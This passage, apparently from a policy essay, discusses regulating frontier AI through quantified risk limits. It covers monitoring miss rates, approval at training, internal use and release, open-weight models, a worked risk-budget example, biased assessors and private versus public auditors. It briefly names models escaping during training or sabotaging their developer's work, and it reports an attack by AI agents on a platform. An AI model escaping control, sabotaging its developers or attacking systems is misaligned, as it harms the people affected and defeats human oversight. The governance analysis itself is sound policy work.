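A near miss can show that an assumption is wrong long before a disaster does. Suppose a developer estimates risk by assuming that monitoring misses one dangerous action in 100, then discovers that it missed two of the last ten. At the assumed rate, the chance of two or more misses in ten is less than half a per cent, so the assumption is almost certainly wrong. If monitoring misses one action in five, the risk from undetected actions is 20 times the estimate.

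A company that reports such a failure may face lawsuits and bad publicity. The participants in Jackson's workshop therefore suggested legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and a neutral organisation to receive the reports. Their model was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. They also wanted to restrict the most sensitive details to trusted technical bodies, because a full description of an attack could help an attacker.

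A compliance test can't fully protect companies that report failures. A regulator can promise not to fine a company for reporting that its monitoring failed, but if the new risk estimate is above the limit, the regulator still has to withdraw its approval. So the companies with the most alarming information would still have a reason to hide it.

### When a developer would need approval

Russell wants companies to get approval before they deploy a system. Koessler and colleagues say a risk limit could also govern the decision to start a large training run. A regulator would probably need to cover a decision between those two, when the company begins to use the model internally. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, before any customer has used it. Approval at release would also never apply to the powerful internal model that Anthropic described in August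 2026 and didn't plan to release.

| Decision | Main dangers | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Theft of the weights, escape during training | Tests of earlier and smaller models, security checks |
| Use the model internally | Theft, escape, sabotage of the company's work | Tests of the finished model, monitoring of limited use |
| Release the model | All of these, and misuse by customers | Tests of safeguards, experience from internal use |

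Before training, the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do, so risk estimates are least reliable then. The regulator could approve a training run provisionally and require the developer to stop for tests at set intervals. The regulator would also have to count the risk from all three activities against the same yearly share.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. These developers can't block a dangerous user or withdraw a model, and they learn little about how people use it. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Monitoring and reassessment lose most of their value, because the developers can't act on what they discover.

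A developer that wants to publish a model for download would therefore have to show that the model's risk is below the limit without safeguards. Suppose safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts at misuse, and the yearly risk is one in a million when the company runs the model itself. Publishing the model would raise the risk to ten in a million. If the limit were five in a million, the model would be well below it on the company's servers but at twice the limit once published.

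The estimate would also have to cover many years, during which other people may build better tools around the model. A published model uses up part of the developer's share every year. If a developer publishes one model a year and each adds a yearly risk of 10⁻⁶, the first five use up a yearly share of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The total risk grows more slowly if attackers abandon the older models for the newest one.

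A regulator could make the developer run the model on its own servers for a year before publishing it. That would show what people try to do with the model, but not what they could do after removing its safeguards.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the regulator decides that the whole industry may have at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. It divides this limit of 10⁻⁴ equally among five developers, and each developer's part equally among biological attacks, chemical attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each developer then has a share of

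10⁻⁴ / (5 × 4) = 5 × 10⁻⁶

for each area, or one in 200,000 a year. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating AI risk continually, applies the same idea to a single AI system and splits its risk budget among datasets, hardware and models.

One developer's estimate of its risk from biological attacks has a median of 10⁻⁶ and a 95th percentile of 10⁻⁴. The developer therefore sees an even chance that the true risk is below one in a million and a 5 per cent chance that it is above one in 10,000.

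Assume that the estimate is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore

σ = ln(10⁻⁴ / 10⁻⁶) / 1.645 ≈ 2.8,

and the mean is

10⁻⁶ × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵.

| Figure | Value | Compared with the share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10⁻⁶ | One fifth | Pass |
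| Mean | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 times | Fail |
| 95th percentile | 10⁻⁴ | 20 times | Fail |

Whether the developer passes depends on which figure the regulator uses, so legislators would have to specify the figure as well as the limit. Letting the developer move its allowance between areas would not help here, because its total allowance for all four is 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the mean for biological attacks alone is two and a half times that.

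### Which figure should count

The mean is the best measure for a limit on the whole industry. If a developer is unsure of its risk, the chance of a disaster is the average over the possibilities. Means can also be added across developers, unlike medians. Suppose all 20 estimates had a median of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the same spread as in the example. Every developer would pass on the median in every area, but the expected number of disasters would be about 20 × 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 50 = 5 × 10⁻³ a year, or one in 200 years, which is 50 times what the industry limit allows.

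The mean's weakness is that it depends heavily on extreme cases. In the example, about 88 per cent of the mean comes from the worst 5 per cent of the possibilities, the ones experts know least about.

A regulator could avoid this by using the 95th percentile, but that would ignore how bad the worst cases are. Banks have the same problem. Touzet and colleagues explain that Value-at-Risk, a standard measure in finance, is a percentile. A portfolio with a one-day 95 per cent Value-at-Risk of $1 million should lose more than that on only one day in 20, but the figure doesn't measure how much more. Another measure, Conditional Value-at-Risk, gives the average loss on those bad days. In the example, the equivalent average is about 9 × 10⁻⁴, nine times the 95th percentile.

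To pass on the mean, the developer could make the model safer, so that the whole estimate falls tenfold. Or it could keep the median at 10⁻⁶ and collect enough evidence to bring the 95th percentile down from 10⁻⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Rewarding better evidence is sensible, but the developer can get the same result by asking overconfident experts.

### The incentive to underestimate

To make low estimates harder to produce, Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies use more assessors, from different backgrounds and from outside the company. They also suggest dividing a biological attack into its stages and giving each stage to a different assessor. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily steer the final result.

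This protects against an assessor who wants a particular answer, but not against a company that chooses optimistic assessors. The developer in the example needs a tenfold reduction. If there are five stages and each assessor understates the chance of success by 37 per cent, an error that would not look suspicious on its own, the final estimate is ten times too low, because 0.63⁵ is about 0.1.

The regulator should therefore choose the assessors itself. It could also ask them questions it knows the answers to, and give less weight to assessors whose ranges are too narrow. That would help most with cyberattacks, because there are many recent ones to ask about.

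### When rivals release similar models

A developer can also report a low risk without misjudging anything if the rules let it choose the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people is 10⁻⁵ without advanced AI, and 3 × 10⁻⁵ once attackers can use any one of five similar models. Together, the five models have tripled the risk. But each developer can truthfully argue that its own marginal risk is zero by the but-for test, because attackers would otherwise have used a rival's model.

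The regulator could prevent this by fixing one baseline for everybody, such as a world without any of the five models. It would estimate the joint increase of 2 × 10⁻⁵ once and divide it among the developers. Each would be responsible for 4 × 10⁻⁶, just under its share.

However, if the increase were divided equally, a sixth company releasing a similar model would reduce each company's share to about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ even though the danger stayed the same. A developer with excellent safeguards would also be held responsible for risk created by careless rivals. It would be fairer to divide the increase according to how easily attackers can get help from each model. If one company published its model's weights and the other four had strong safeguards, nearly all of the increase would be assigned to the company that published.

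### New companies and foreign ones

The five developers in the example use up the whole limit. If the regulator admitted a sixth on equal terms, each share would fall from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4.2 × 10⁻⁶. A company with an estimate of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ would then exceed its share without having changed anything.

The regulator could keep part of the limit in reserve for newcomers, but then the first five companies would get smaller shares from the start. It could also let companies trade their shares. Trading would keep the total fixed and reward companies for reducing their risk, though established companies could buy up shares to keep competitors out.

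Developers in other countries also contribute to the total risk. If they alone posed a yearly risk of 10⁻⁴, a national regulator would have no risk left to allocate to domestic companies. It could still hold those companies to a limit, but it couldn't promise its citizens that the risk from the whole industry was below 10⁻⁴.

### Unlisted harms and unusable estimates

A developer can be well below its limit for every listed harm and still cause one that nobody listed. The regulator could set aside half of the industry limit for such harms, which would reduce each share in the example to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. But the regulator would have no evidence that half was the right amount. Fixed requirements are probably more useful here. For example, a developer that can shut down its model within minutes has some protection against dangers it didn't foresee, as long as it notices them.

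Some estimates will be too uncertain to compare with any limit. Under the strict version of the rule, the regulator would then refuse permission. A more lenient regulator could let the developer release the model to a small group of customers with verified identities and collect evidence. This reduces the risk of misuse because fewer attackers have access to the model. It does much less to reduce the risk of loss of control, which could start with a single copy.

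### A licensing agency or private regulators

A government could have a licensing agency check the estimates, as it does for nuclear plants. The agency would not depend on AI companies for its income. It could also use classified intelligence about attackers, which private reviewers may never see. But it would have to compete with AI companies to hire people who understand the models.

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, doubt that governments can keep up. They note that Alphabet alone spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. They propose that governments license private regulators and require every AI company to hire one. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at the University of Toronto, was also affiliated with it.

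In a regulatory market, the government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators decide how to reach it and compete for customers on price and efficiency. A regulator can lose its licence if its customers miss the target. The compliance test leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, but in this scheme the private regulator would make that choice. A later version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), describes the private regulator's role as turning the outcomes set by the government into technical requirements.

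Clark and Hadfield think the government might have to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They also expect regulators to have a reason to expose competitors who cheat, and think companies may share data more willingly with a regulator under a private contract than with the state.

These advantages are smaller for frontier AI because so few companies develop it. Clark and Hadfield admit that two or three companies can't sustain a competitive market. With five developers and two private regulators, one regulator would have at most two customers and would lose at least half its income if one left. It might therefore hesitate to reject a customer's model. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of such markets, also assumes that there will probably be fewer regulators than AI companies. It leaves open whether people would leave AI companies to found new regulators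 or whether existing institutions would take over the market.

Clark and Hadfield recognise that private regulators might help their customers cheat. They cite credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings about private involvement in regulation. Their main safeguard is that the government measures the results. It can do this for car accidents, but not for very rare disasters. For those, it would have to examine the regulator's methods and risk models, which requires the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

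A combination of the two looks more promising. A public agency could assign private reviewers at random, pay them from a levy on developers and make the final decision itself. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment among the ways to reduce conflicts of interest. The agency could also restrict job moves between reviewers and the companies they review, as a California Assembly committee wanted for AI auditors in 2025. The agency would still need enough specialists of its own to recognise a bad review.

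### Who would do the work

Developers would probably find it harder to recruit enough experts than to pay for their estimates. At the price of SaferAI's ransomware estimates, $10,000 per scenario, 100 scenarios would cost a developer $1 million, which is little compared with the cost of an AI model. But with nine experts per scenario, the developer would also have to fill 900 places on expert panels, and most of the experts SaferAI approached did not take part. Five developers would need to fill 4,500 places unless they shared their estimates.

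Investigating a real incident can cost much more. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An investigator that relies on the company it is investigating for funding and tools is hardly independent, even if its findings are sound.

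Some governments have begun to create demand for reviewers. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large AI companies to have yearly independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The audits cover the companies' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026), so the auditors don't have to compare a risk estimate with a limit. Even so, Bramwell presents the audit as work for a profession that doesn't exist yet (*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, 2026).

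California is trying to build that profession first. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes new laws that create a register of AI auditors and a framework for organisations that verify AI systems. Stan reports that the state must start certifying these organisations by January 2028. But no developer has to hire one. In a letter, BSA, a software industry association, welcomed amendments that made this clear and removed plans for minimum safety standards.

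Even trained reviewers would lack reliable methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls assessing AI systems an open technical and policy challenge. The organisation's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company might use a reviewer's approval to defend itself in court after a disaster the reviewer failed to foresee.
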